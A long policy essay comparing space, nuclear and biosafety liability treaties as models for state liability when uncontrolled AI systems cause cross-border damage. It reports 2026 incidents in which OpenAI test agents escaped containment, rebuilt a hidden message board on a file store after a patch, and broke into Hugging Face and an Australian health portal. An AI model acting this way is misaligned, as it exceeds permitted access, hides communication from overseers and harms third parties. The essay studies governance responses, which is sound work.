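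The treaty would have to state that a model copying itself is not launching a new object. Otherwise the Convention's words about territory could make Brazil a launching state because a model had broken into a Brazilian company's computers. Nuclear law avoids this difficulty because an escaped model is like a leak. If fallout from a French reactor settled on Swiss snow and the meltwater carried it into Italy, Italian victims would claim from the French operator, and Switzerland would owe nothing under the conventions for being in between.

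Brazil could still be responsible for its own conduct. Once Portugal had told Brazilian officials which servers the model was using, due diligence would require the officials to take reasonable steps to disconnect those servers. If they did nothing for a month, Portugal could argue, as Britain did against Albania in *Corfu Channel*, that Brazil had known of a danger on its territory and let it continue.

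The case is harder if the escaped model uses its Brazilian servers to train a different model, which then causes the damage. No person decided to train the second model, so it has no developer in the usual sense. A treaty could treat it as part of the first, as the space treaty treats fragments, and trace it back to the last people who chose to run the system, who were at the British company.

### Keeping a register

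All of this assumes that Portugal can find out which model damaged its hospitals. In space law, the Registration Convention is meant to help with this problem. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1974, and 78 states had ratified it by January 2026. For each space object it registers, a state must give the United Nations the names of the launching states, a registration number, the date and place of launch, and the object's basic orbital details and general function. If an object causes damage and the victim can't identify it, other members, especially those with tracking equipment, must help as far as they can.

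A launching state is liable for damage whether or not it registered its satellite, so the register is useful mainly as evidence. An AI equivalent could list each powerful model, its developer, the developer's home state, the date of training and the places where the weights are kept. Companies would also have to report when weights were stolen or published. A 2007 General Assembly resolution moved space law slightly in that direction by recommending that states also report changes such as a satellite ceasing to work.

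The register could also hold a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights. A matching code would prove that a copy found in Brazil was identical to the registered model. But changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different code, so thieves could defeat this check in seconds. Investigators would then have to compare how the two models behave, which is less certain.

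Registration would also have to happen earlier than it does for satellites. States only have to send the United Nations information about a satellite "as soon as practicable", and a stolen model could do all its damage before it was registered. The register would therefore have to cover models still in testing, such as the one that got into Australia's Medicare portal, and developers would object to telling governments about products they had not announced. A confidential register might satisfy them, if enough states trusted whoever kept it.

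### Which state to choose

An AI treaty would have to make a particular state liable, whichever regime it followed. The table shows who would pay for the damage in Portugal under each of the main options.

| State that pays | Thieves copy the model | The company publishes the weights | The model copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's home state | Britain | Britain | Britain |
| State where the training took place | Britain | Britain, and Brazil if retraining counts | Britain |
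| State where the developer released the model | None | Britain | None |
| State where the copy was running | Brazil | Brazil | Brazil |
| State where the user was | The thieves' country, if anyone can identify it | Brazil | None |

The place of training is attractive because a large training run needs many chips in buildings that are hard to hide. But companies can choose where to rent the chips. If the British company had trained its model in Norway, Norway would pay for the mistakes of a company it does not regulate, and Britain would pay nothing. Norway might then require foreign developers to carry insurance, which would be useful, or turn them away. Developers would also have a reason to train their models in countries outside the treaty.

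The place of release is easy to establish for a published model. This option would help victims of published models, but it would not cover companies that keep their weights private, even if they guarded them badly. It would discourage open publication more than any of the others, because only publication would make a state liable. A company could also easily avoid it by having a foreign subsidiary upload the files.

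Making the host state pay has one practical advantage, because that state can switch the servers off. It would also encourage governments to make their data centres check who their customers are. But the developer and its home state would escape liability, so developers would have no new reason to guard their weights or hesitate before publishing them. A small country with many servers could face claims it could not pay. Criminals could move their copies to a non-member country, or run them on thousands of hacked computers in dozens of countries, so that each country had only a tiny share of the blame.

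One option is to make the state where the user was liable, so that it pays for the decision to run the model. This seems fair when the user is a careless company that can be located. But it would leave developers free to publish what they like, and it would fail when the user is unknown or there is no user, which are the cases a treaty on uncontrolled AI systems is mostly for.

The argument for the developer's home state has some support from space lawyers. In his commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, Stefan-Michael Wedenig of McGill University asks which state answers for AI on board a spacecraft. He relies on Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, and notes that writers seem to agree that "national activities in outer space" can include work on the ground if it is primarily and deliberately directed at space, so writing software specially for spacecraft qualifies. He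 regards the activity as "national" for the state with jurisdiction over the developer, because only that state can authorise and supervise the developer's work.

In a 2024 conference abstract, Wedenig and Nelson add that the developer's state is generally best placed to control how an AI system is made, and that states may not realise how much they could be answerable for. They present this as a possible reading of an open-ended article, and Wedenig calls his commentary preliminary. Nelson also wrote the history of Article VI discussed earlier.

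Their argument is too narrow for an AI treaty. It covers responsibility for breaches of the 1967 treaty, but does not make the software developer's state a launching state that must pay for accidents. It also depends on the software having a purpose in space. If a satellite company installed a general-purpose model that anybody could download, the developer's state could deny responsibility because the developer's work was not directed mainly at space. Only the reason behind the argument carries over to ordinary AI, namely that responsibility should lie with the government able to supervise the people who build the system.

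That reason seems the best available for thefts and escapes, since it gives the same answer for every event the hospitals might suffer and rewards governments that make their companies careful. It has two weaknesses. Wedenig acknowledges that engineers working on one system may be in several countries, which could make several states responsible. Companies can also move their headquarters. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries that impose few requirements, and an AI company could likewise choose a country that wanted the taxes and expected never to pay a claim.

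Space law partly prevents this by using several tests at once to decide which states are liable. An American rocket company that moves its launches to New Zealand makes New Zealand a launching state, but probably does not release the United States from liability. An AI treaty could similarly make both the developer's home state and the state where it trained the model liable. Victims would then lose their claim only if the company moved both its management and its computing to countries outside the treaty. If a British company trained its model in Norway, Norway would carry some of the risk, but it could claim back from Britain the compensation it paid, as one launching state can from another.

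Members could deal with the companies that did move by copying a rule on nuclear transport. Under the Paris Convention, a state may refuse to let a foreign operator's material cross its territory unless the operator accepts a higher limit of liability, up to the maximum that applies to the state's own operators. Members of an AI treaty could require the same cover from any foreign developer that wanted to sell its models or rent servers in their territory. Most large developers would probably accept this to keep their customers. The rule would not affect a developer in a non-member country that sold nothing abroad. If thieves copied that developer's weights, Portugal could claim from Brazil at most.

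## Whether AI damage could be proved, valued and paid for

Portugal could use none of these rules until it had shown whose model damaged its hospitals. Under a no-fault rule, a claimant must still prove who caused what damage, though not that they were careless. For example, a postman claiming against a dog's owner would have to show that her dog bit him and that the bite made him miss two weeks' work, but not that she had left her gate open.

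### Whose satellite, and whose model

In 1978, Canada had little trouble proving where the debris came from. Two months before the crash, a United Nations document had recorded the launch of Cosmos 954. A Canadian nuclear laboratory tested the debris, and three weeks after the crash a Soviet scientist confirmed its origin to a UN subcommittee. In May the Soviet embassy admitted in writing that fragments found in the Northwest Territories came from the satellite. Canada could therefore call the origin "beyond doubt" in its claim.

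Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in which the company could not identify the AI model used, despite having a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used AI tools to work out from the log, within hours, how the intruder had got in, which passwords it had touched and which activity was a decoy. But it did not know whether someone had got round the safeguards on a commercial model or was running one whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face had to analyse the log with an open model on its own machines, because the safety filters on commercial models blocked the real attack commands in it.

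Tracing the connections back might have led to the wrong people. The agents worked from many short-lived machines and kept moving their control server between public services. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had also got into four accounts on four outside services and used one account as a relay, so an investigator could have traced the traffic to that account's owner.

OpenAI itself took several days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had been exploiting flaws in Artifactory, a file store attached to its testing system, since May, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) gives the later dates. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, the day of the announcement, still unaware of this. On 20 July it asked Hugging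 Face to cancel access credentials that an internal investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then understood that the two companies were investigating the same break-in.

Weil points out that a lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident would face none of the usual practical obstacles. The defendant has named itself, has described in a blog post how it weakened the safeguards, and has the money to pay. Most claimants could not count on that, because a company with poor logs would not have discovered its role and a dishonest one could have kept quiet.

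Australia depended on OpenAI even more, because Australian systems never detected the intrusion into the Medicare portal. Albanese said the investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. Without that review, Australia would not have known it had anything to claim for.

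### Tracing an action or a copy

Computer scientists have worked on ways to trace an action to the model behind it. Some want AI agents to carry identifiers that name the person or company answerable for them. This should help with agents that book flights or place orders. An agent that enters a server with a stolen password is unlikely to identify itself, so investigators would need logs from the developer or from the company renting out the computers.

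Models also have recognisable patterns in their output, and researchers can often identify a known model by asking it a few well-chosen questions. Hugging Face could not do this because it had only a record of commands and could not question whatever had sent them. One of the models was also an internal prototype, so nobody outside OpenAI had a sample for comparison.

A stolen copy is easier to trace if investigators can get hold of it, for example if the Brazilian police seize the thieves' servers. Retraining usually changes the weights only slightly, so a retrained copy stays much closer to its parent than to a separately trained model. Its answers also tend to resemble the parent's, and research from 2025 suggests that statistical tests can often identify the parent from the answers alone.

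A developer can also prepare evidence by training its model to give an odd answer to a secret question. These fingerprints often survive ordinary retraining, but attackers who know roughly what to look for have suppressed them. Thieves could also use the stolen model's answers to train a new model that has none of the original's weights.

These results come mostly from laboratory tests on models whose origins the researchers already knew. A court would want to know how often the tests misidentify a model's parent. The British developer could argue that two models resemble each other because their makers trained them on the same internet text, or because one was trained on the other's published answers.

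For agents that a developer runs itself, a treaty could rely on logs instead. Portugal would circulate the times of the attack and the internet addresses involved, and each member state would make its large developers search their records within, say, 30 days. If a developer refused or had deleted its logs, the tribunal could presume that its model was responsible unless the developer proved otherwise. The developer's logs would not help with a stolen copy, because they don't record what the thieves do with it. In that case the treaty would have to require Brazil to preserve the servers.

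Portugal would also have to show that the model did the damage. A criminal gang might have used the same security hole to get into the hospitals' computers that week. A rule in the nuclear conventions would help here. It treats damage from mixed causes as nuclear damage if the causes can't reasonably be separated. Under a similar rule for AI, the liable party would pay for all the records that either intruder might have deleted. That would be hard on the developer, but the hospitals can't tell which intruder deleted which file.

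### What would count as damage

The 1972 Convention covers death, injury, other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. Pedrazzi thinks its drafters mainly had physical impact in mind, and perhaps contamination. The amended nuclear conventions also cover some economic losses and the cost of restoring the environment and of reasonable preventive measures. The AI incidents of 2026 have mostly caused other kinds of trouble. Agents got into files, the owners had to check and rebuild their systems, and at least one service closed.

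The intrusion into the Medicare portal is a good test of both definitions, assuming a treaty had copied one of them and Australia could identify OpenAI's agent. Australia would receive no compensation for the intrusion itself. The agent read files and left a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no sign that it had deleted anything. Schwartz and Berlin thought Canada could not claim for the mere trespass of a satellite, and a harmless trespass on a server is much the same. The nuclear list does not include trespass either.

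In another case, an OpenAI model researching wildfires used specially written queries to work out hidden details of a New South Wales database on past fires, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. The owner could probably claim little beyond the cost of checking the database.

The cost of the forensic investigation is the strongest part of an Australian claim. Canada argued that its land was unfit for use until someone had searched it, and Australia could argue the same about a server that someone else's AI agent had entered. The investigation was reasonable despite OpenAI's reassurance, because Australia's own systems had missed the intrusion and the government had only the company's account of what the agent had done.

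However, no tribunal has ruled on Canada's argument under the 1972 wording. The UN principle that supports it also covers the cost of help from third parties, but it applies only to nuclear power sources in space. Under the nuclear wording, the cost of preventive measures counts as damage if the measures are reasonable and aim to prevent or limit the other kinds of damage on the list. OpenAI could reply that there was nothing left to prevent by September, because its agent had been gone for almost three months and the portal held no personal records.

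The amount would be modest in any case. Canada's claim left out wages and equipment it would have paid for anyway. According to tabled emails described by Information Age, analysts worked on the Medicare case overnight, but their security centre runs around the clock anyway. Under Canada's method, Australia could claim for outside experts and perhaps overtime.

Australia could not expect OpenAI's home state to pay for a better website, because compensation restores a victim to its earlier position, and Australia had an old portal with a security hole. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes a dated system whose contents the minister wanted on the government's newer data site. 24 Ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, an Albanian-language article that cites Reuters, reports that the government has permanently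 shut the portal down. The academics who used the portal lost some convenience while the data moved, but neither space law's nor nuclear law's definition of damage covers that.

OpenAI might also blame the victim, since the portal was vulnerable and Services Australia took about a day and a half to notice the company's email. Space and nuclear law reduce compensation only if the victim was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Running an old server and missing an email in a public inbox are probably ordinary carelessness, and the delay did not cause the intrusion.

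The hospitals in Porto would have a better claim, because they lost patient records. But lawyers disagree about whether deleted data is damaged property, and a treaty should settle this by listing the cost of restoring data and systems as compensable damage. If a patient died during the shutdown, the death would count as damage under either definition. The family would still have to show that the missing records caused it, which is difficult when the patient was already seriously ill.

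A large leak of personal records would fall entirely or almost entirely outside both definitions. Human hackers have already caused several such leaks in Australia. In 2024 MediSecure, a company that handled electronic prescriptions, disclosed a breach that exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people, and it later went into administration. If a foreign company's AI agent caused a similar breach, most of the patients would have no injury or property damage to claim for. A treaty could give each of them a fixed sum, but even €100 a person would come to €1.29 billion. Governments might therefore leave privacy out of the treaty or limit compensation for it to a small amount.

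Space and nuclear liability regimes are least suited to slow harm with many contributors. If several companies' chatbots gave slightly bad medical advice in dozens of countries over ten years, and hospital admissions rose a little, statisticians might detect the increase, but no patient could show which chatbot, if any, had put them in hospital. The 1972 Convention requires a fairly direct link between the object and the damage. Even if the 2025 climate opinion lets a state claim against any one contributor, someone still has to work out that contributor's share. Safety rules, or a levy that pays for health services, would suit this kind of harm better than a liability treaty limited to uncontrolled AI systems.

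### A €2 billion accident

The stolen model from the previous section can be used to compare compensation under each regime. Thieves copy a British company's model weights from servers in Ireland, run the model in Brazil and damage six Portuguese hospitals. Suppose the damage comes to €2 billion, Portugal can prove all of it and the treaty covers all of it.

The calculation also assumes that all four countries have joined the treaty, which makes Britain liable as the developer's home state. The nuclear version uses the minimum amounts in the amended Paris and Brussels conventions, and the six attacks count as one incident. The last two rows of the table instead assume there is no treaty, so Portugal has to rely on Britain's duty of due diligence.

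| Regime | Developer | Britain | All members together | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space model | Whatever Britain recovers from it under British law | €2 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| European nuclear model | €700 million | €500 million | €300 million | €500 million |
| Existing state duties, carelessness not shown | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | €2 billion |
| Existing state duties, carelessness and causation shown | Nothing | Up to €2 billion | Nothing | Possibly nothing |

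Under the nuclear model, the hospitals would get 75 cents for each euro of damage if the court divided the money in proportion to their losses. Under the Paris Convention without the Brussels money, they would get 35 cents. If British law left the developer's liability unlimited, they could claim the missing €500 million from the company's other assets.

The result depends heavily on what counts as an incident. If a court treated each hospital as a separate incident and the damage was spread evenly, each would have lost about €333 million. That is below the €700 million limit, so the developer would owe the full €2 billion, and the public funds would pay only if the developer's insurance fell short. The hospitals would receive €500 million more under this reading, provided the insurer had agreed to cover six incidents.

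Under the space model, Britain would pay for the full €2 billion of damage. If it limited what it could recover from the developer to €60 million, as it normally has for satellite companies, taxpayers would pay the other €1.94 billion.

The space model's figure is also only what Portugal would be owed, and Portugal might collect less, because a Claims Commission's award is normally just a recommendation. Canada settled for about half of what it had claimed. If Portugal did the same, it would collect about €1 billion, less than the nuclear funds would provide. For this accident, Portugal is better off under the space model only if it expects to collect more than three-quarters of its claim.

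The comparison changes for larger accidents because the nuclear funds stop at €1.5 billion. If the damage were €3 billion, a settlement for half the claim would match the nuclear funds, and for greater damage it would exceed them. If the damage were €10 billion, Portugal would do better under the space model if it collected more than 15% of its claim. A government that mainly fears moderate accidents should therefore prefer the nuclear model, which provides smaller but more dependable sums, while one that mainly fears very large accidents has more reason to want the space model.

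To recover anything under existing state duties, Portugal would have to show that Britain failed to take reasonable steps, such as requiring the company to secure its model weights, and that those steps would probably have stopped the theft. If it succeeded, it could in principle recover all its losses, although a court might make it seek part of the money from Ireland or Brazil. If it failed, the hospitals would be left with a negligence claim against the company.

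### Harm too large for any payment

If the damage were €100 billion, the layers of compensation in the European nuclear regime would cover 1.5% of it. Under the space model, Britain would owe the full amount if it were liable. That is roughly 3% of its yearly national income, which it could probably pay over time. Some possible AI accidents are worse. Money can't replace a city's population, and no compensation could be paid if the disaster destroyed the liable state or left nobody alive to claim it.

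Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent once the damage exceeds what the defendant could pay. Weil notes that an escape like the one in July could have reached critical infrastructure and caused more damage than any developer could pay for. Compulsory insurance raises that limit, but some risks are too large to insure. The space model raises it much further because it makes states liable, and a state can pay more than a company.

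Even without the threat of liability, Britain has strong reasons to prevent a disaster that would kill British people. Liability also gives it a reason to prevent damage that falls mostly abroad, such as the shutdown of Portugal's hospitals, and the worst disasters would cross borders.

Liability can do more about the small accidents that come first. A harmless escape and a catastrophic one may begin with the same failure. As far as anyone can tell, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were only trying to get the answers to their test. Weil worries that once OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and its containment had failed, that narrow aim was the only remaining barrier to worse harm. If companies and their home states have to pay for minor escapes, they have a reason to build the other barriers properly, which would also make the worst escapes less likely.

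A minor incident can give a warning that fails to prevent a more serious one, as happened in OpenAI's test systems. In early July, OpenAI's agents overloaded the Artifactory file store and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, found that the agents had been using the store as a message board, cleared the board, patched the flaw and resumed training. Two days later the agents rebuilt the board by a different method, and they later broke into Hugging Face.

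OpenAI lost little more than staff time in the outage. If an escape from the test environment had led to a higher insurance premium or an inspection, someone outside the company might have asked for more than a patch before training resumed. OpenAI did become more cautious without any liability rule. In August one of its researchers told a security conference that the company was slowing its research to improve security. But by then its agents had broken into someone else's systems, and the publicity alone gave it a reason to act.

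A treaty could make early warnings matter more by making developers pay for near misses. Weil's punitive damages are one way to do this, but they require a victim to sue, and Hugging Face has shown little inclination to do so. A fixed charge would not need a victim. For example, a developer might pay €5 million into the common fund whenever a system got out of its test environment, with a large discount if it reported the escape within a week. Without the discount, a charge on known escapes would reward companies for not looking for them. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because it searched its own records.

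A company can learn from charges and premiums only about dangers that cause small accidents first. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous harm, there would be no earlier accidents for insurers to price or victims to claim for. To guard against that, governments would have to examine powerful models before companies ran them, and be able to refuse permission.

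## Whether states would accept such a treaty and honour it

A government can license AI companies without promising anything to foreigners, but a liability treaty would require it to pay for damage abroad that it owes nothing for today. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such a duty for space objects in 1972, after about nine years of talks.

### How the superpowers came to agree

Hailbronner (1970), in *Liability for Damage Caused by Spacecraft*, reports general agreement on the main rule, that a launching state should pay without proof of fault.

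The Soviet Union delayed the Liability Convention. Reis, the chief American negotiator from 1967, recalls in *Some Reflection on the Liability Convention for Outer Space* that the United States proposed a convention in 1963 and found it hard to get Moscow's serious attention. He says the Soviet Union preferred not to make proposals in its own name and relied on Hungary instead. A mid-1960s American report in the files of the NRO, the agency that runs US spy satellites, says the Soviet bloc appeared to have instructions to prevent a final agreement.

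The arguments were about the terms:

| Question | The United States and its allies | The Soviet bloc | The 1972 Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that sets the compensation | International law and fairness, in the American and Italian drafts | The launching state's own law | International law, justice and equity |
| Damage from a natural disaster | The launching state still pays | Excused, in Hungary's first draft | The launching state still pays |
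| Nuclear damage | Covered | Left to a separate treaty | Not excluded |
| Maximum amount | A limit, in the American draft only | A limit for nuclear damage | No limit |
| Disputes that talks can't settle | A decision by an outside body | A committee with equal numbers from each side | A commission of three, whose award binds only if both sides agree |

The Soviet Union conceded most of the points that affected the amount of compensation, while Western governments gave way on enforcement. Under the Soviet bloc's proposal on nuclear damage, Canada could not have invoked the Convention over Cosmos 954. Reis gives much of the credit for the deal to India, which brought the two sides together for informal talks in New Delhi in March 1969. He thought the result met the basic American goals, but admitted that readers might discount his opinion because he had negotiated it.

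The United States wanted the treaty partly because it expected to be a victim. According to Reis, it sought prompt and fair compensation for Americans hit by pieces of foreign spacecraft, which in the 1960s were mostly Soviet. The superpowers also wanted other countries to return astronauts and space objects that came down on their territory. In December 1967 the UN General Assembly commended an agreement to do this, and the same resolution called for urgent work on liability.

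Few states had to worry about paying under the Convention, because only six countries had put a satellite into orbit with their own rockets when it opened for signature in March 1972. Hailbronner complained that the negotiators assumed only states would go into space. He expected many private companies to follow soon, and thought they might then have to be liable first and their states second, with compulsory insurance. The Convention didn't adopt this arrangement, which is close to the nuclear model.

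Dembling, who had been a member of the American delegation, wrote in *A Liability Treaty for Outer Space Activities* (1970) that space flight had caused no deaths, injuries or appreciable property damage that would support an international claim, and that no state had made one. This record probably made it easier for states to accept unlimited liability, although neither Dembling nor Reis says so.

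### The same conditions applied to AI

A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train the most capable AI models. If the developer's home state had to pay for damage, a few governments would carry most of the risk, as they did under the 1972 Space Liability Convention. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the most to lose then, also feared each other's accidents. A similar treaty on AI would appeal to the United States only if it feared damage from Chinese AI and thought it could prove where the AI came from. An AI's origin is harder to prove than that of space debris, which can be identified by its lettering.

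The most important difference between AI and spaceflight in 1972 is probably that private companies run most advanced AI. The superpowers were then promising to pay mainly for damage from rockets they launched themselves, and they might have refused if companies had been launching most of them. The nuclear conventions of the same period are a better guide to what governments accept when companies run the dangerous activity, and they make the operator liable first.

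Many of AI's victims use AI themselves, but this does not weaken the analogy with space law much. The Convention's preamble refers to the common interest of all mankind in exploring space, so its drafters thought that everybody benefited. Dembling argued that the state that benefits most should bear the risk, and American and Chinese AI companies earn far more from AI than Portugal does.

Compensation could be expensive, because one faulty model can cause harm in thousands of places at once. The United States already wanted a limit on liability for space accidents in the 1960s. Dembling writes that the case for a limit would have been weaker without speculation about nuclear accidents costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments that can imagine an AI accident costing €100 billion would probably insist on a cap, and Portugal would then lose the main advantage of the space model over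 the nuclear one, which is that it has no cap.

Host countries would object too. During the space talks, France warned that automatic liability would discourage countries from lending their territory for launches. The final text made those countries liable anyway. Australia had already secured a promise to cover its losses and any claims against it, in a 1964 agreement with Britain and the European rocket organisation ELDO. A country with many data centres could ask foreign AI developers, or their governments, for a similar promise.

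### When states put the bill elsewhere

In 1962, the year the UN's space lawyers first discussed liability, a conference in Brussels adopted a convention that made the operator of a nuclear-powered ship absolutely liable for nuclear damage, up to about $100 million. The state that licensed the ship had to cover whatever the operator's insurance did not, within the same limit. For a warship, the operator was the state itself. The United States and the Soviet Union objected to the inclusion of warships, and the convention has never entered into force.

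The United States made separate agreements with the countries that its nuclear merchant ship, the *Savannah*, was to visit. Hailbronner gives the liability limit in these agreements as half a billion dollars, five times the figure in the convention. For warships, Congress declared in 1974 that American policy was to pay for proven damage from a reactor accident. Because this promise was made in domestic law, Congress could change it without other countries' consent.

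Military secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the same two governments accepted liability for military satellites ten years later. Two other differences probably mattered. The ships convention would have let victims sue in their own country's courts, while the space treaty sends claims through diplomats. A ship also needs permission to enter a foreign port, so the port's government can set terms for each visit. A satellite needs no permission to pass over a country, and separate agreements with every country it passes over would be impractical.

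AI companies resemble both. They need permission to build a data centre in Australia or sell their products there, and the Australian government could attach conditions to that permission. But an agent can break in through the internet without anyone's permission, and it could come from a company that does no business in the country.

The UN's International Law Commission had a chance to make states liable for a broader range of activities. It began work on damage from lawful activities in 1978, and in 2006 it finished a set of principles on who should bear the loss when a dangerous activity causes harm across a border. Pemmaraju Sreenivasa Rao, the Indian lawyer who led the final stage, concluded that governments had accepted state liability only for space. He wanted liability to fall first on whoever had most control over the activity when the accident happened.

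The principles follow that approach even though they are not binding and came after almost thirty years' work. They make the operator liable first, with the state as the last resort, and ask states to require insurance or other financial security. The General Assembly took note of the principles and commended them to governments, which have not turned them into a treaty.

Under Rao's test, the company running an AI system would often be liable, rather than the company that trained it. OpenAI would be liable for the agents in the Medicare portal, and the thieves would be liable for the weights copied from Ireland, though the hospitals would have little chance of getting compensation from them.

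The closest precedent for copied software is the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur protocol of 2010, on genetically modified organisms. Unlike satellites and fuel rods, modified organisms reproduce. Pollen from modified maize can fertilise plants across a border, and their descendants may carry the altered gene for generations. The protocol covers significant damage to biological diversity from organisms that came from abroad, including those that arrived unintentionally or illegally.

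It gives the affected country's authorities a procedure for dealing with the damage. They identify an operator, which can be anybody in direct or indirect control of the organism, such as its developer, exporter, importer or carrier, and require it to contain and repair the damage. If the operator does nothing, the authorities may do the work themselves and recover the cost. Each country decides whether to require insurance, and claims for injury or lost crops depend on its own law.

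The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, which covers damage from genetically modified organisms, doesn't make the exporting state liable. Its drafters considered making states pay when operators couldn't, but dropped the idea. Many importing countries, particularly in Africa, wanted binding international liability rules, while exporters feared for their trade. The protocol was a compromise between them. Six large seed and chemical companies also offered a contract accepting liability for some damage to biodiversity. The United States, Argentina and Canada, all major growers of modified crops, haven't joined even the parent treaty, the Cartagena Protocol.

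A similar treaty on AI would let Portugal choose an operator from a broad list and order it to restore the hospitals' records. Portuguese officials could act within days, without waiting for diplomats, but they might be unable to enforce the order if the British developer had no property in Portugal. The protocol also leaves causation to domestic law, so it does not help with tracing a copy.

Governments negotiated the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, which covers liability for damage from genetically modified organisms, for six years. It entered into force in March 2018, more than seven years after they adopted it. If talks on an AI treaty began now and took as long, the treaty would begin to apply in about 2040.

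### Whether a state would pay

Governments knew in 1971 that compensation awards under the Space Liability Convention would not always be binding. According to the UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1971), a committee endorsed the text by 90 votes to none, with Canada, Iran, Japan and Sweden abstaining. Several governments that voted for it would have preferred awards to bind in every case. Canada proposed a clause under which a state could declare that it would treat awards as binding towards any other state that did the same. The sponsors put the idea in the accompanying resolution instead of the treaty, and Canada dropped its proposal.

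Few states have declared that they will treat awards under the Space Liability Convention as binding, and neither the United States nor Russia has done so. Canada, which had wanted binding awards, later settled for about half of its claim over Cosmos 954.

States often pay for damage after bargaining and without admitting that they had to. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat and its crew became ill. The United States paid Japan $2 million the following year, and the crew received money. Because the United States expressly did not accept legal liability, the payment gave later victims no right to compensation.

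A government that refused to pay for AI damage would rarely have to face a court. The United States, China and Russia do not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Britain and Portugal both accept it, with reservations, so Portugal could probably sue Britain there. Portugal would therefore have a better chance of getting compensation for damage to its hospitals from Britain than from the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are.

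An AI treaty could give an international court jurisdiction over disputes under it, or require members' courts to enforce awards, as the Paris Convention does with judgments against nuclear operators. Either clause would make payment more likely but would also give powerful governments another reason not to join. Compensation from money that a company has already set aside would avoid some of these problems. For example, a London insurer that owed hospitals €700 million would have far fewer grounds to dispute the debt than the British Treasury would.

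The largest gap in such a treaty would be the states that did not join. The United States ratified the Space Liability Convention fairly quickly. The Senate consented in October 1972, and the Convention bound the country a year later, according to SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, a survey of space law. But the United States signed the main treaty on biological diversity in 1993 and has never ratified it. Ratification needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so an American company facing higher costs could block a treaty on AI damage by persuading just over a third of them to vote against it.

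### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

Australia took its complaint to OpenAI. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern", according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he also thought OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the intrusion. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) adds that an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges. These accounts mention no demand that the American government pay. It isn't clear whether Germany raised the takeover of the programmers' wiki with Washington.

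Australia already had several disputes with the United States, and a claim for a few weeks of forensic work would not have been worth another. TimesLIVE describes American anger over Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its charges on platforms that carry Australian news. The US government has also called Australia's plans for user safety "censorship".

The Australian government is preparing domestic legislation, with a bill due in 2027. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, the new regulator will evaluate models itself, and evaluation of open models will be compulsory. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents, though reporting costs a company much less than unlimited compensation would.

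The main step in the United States was the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Better controls might prevent some accidents abroad, but the reported terms do not include compensation for accidents.

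The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help a victim if one government used it to tell the other what had happened, but it doesn't settle who pays.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Governments can compare policies at the dialogue, but it has no mandate to write binding rules. The following month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A liability treaty would still let each country regulate its own companies, but the US government would probably be suspicious of it too.

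The closest thing to an official international rule on compensation for damage caused by AI is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. It requires members to provide remedies in their own legal systems when AI violates human rights, but it doesn't specify who pays or make states liable to one another. If any government has proposed an international liability treaty for AI, the proposal has attracted little notice.

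### What could change their minds

Tran sees substantial political and economic barriers to a binding treaty, but thinks an extreme danger might open a "narrow but consequential window" for binding rules, because governments may find that none of them can cope alone. Tran compares this with states giving the International Monetary Fund powers to deal with financial crises.

The oil pollution conventions are the best evidence that an accident can produce a liability treaty quickly. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran onto rocks off Cornwall and polluted British and French beaches. By November 1969 governments had adopted a convention that made tanker owners strictly liable for oil pollution and required large tankers to carry insurance. A second convention, in 1971, added a compensation fund paid for by oil importers, but neither convention makes the state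 where the ship is registered pay.

Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had adopted one treaty on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and another on helping them with it. They took more than ten years to agree to raise compensation, and the accident did not lead them to accept the kind of liability they had accepted for satellites. After a serious AI accident, governments would therefore probably agree on who must notify whom before they agreed on what companies owe.

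The accident would also have to alarm the right governments. If American AI agents shut down hospitals in Portugal, the Portuguese government would want a treaty, but the treaty would need American consent to be useful. A Chinese system that shut down hospitals in Ohio might do more to advance a treaty, because the United States would again be in the position Reis described, worried about another country's accidents.

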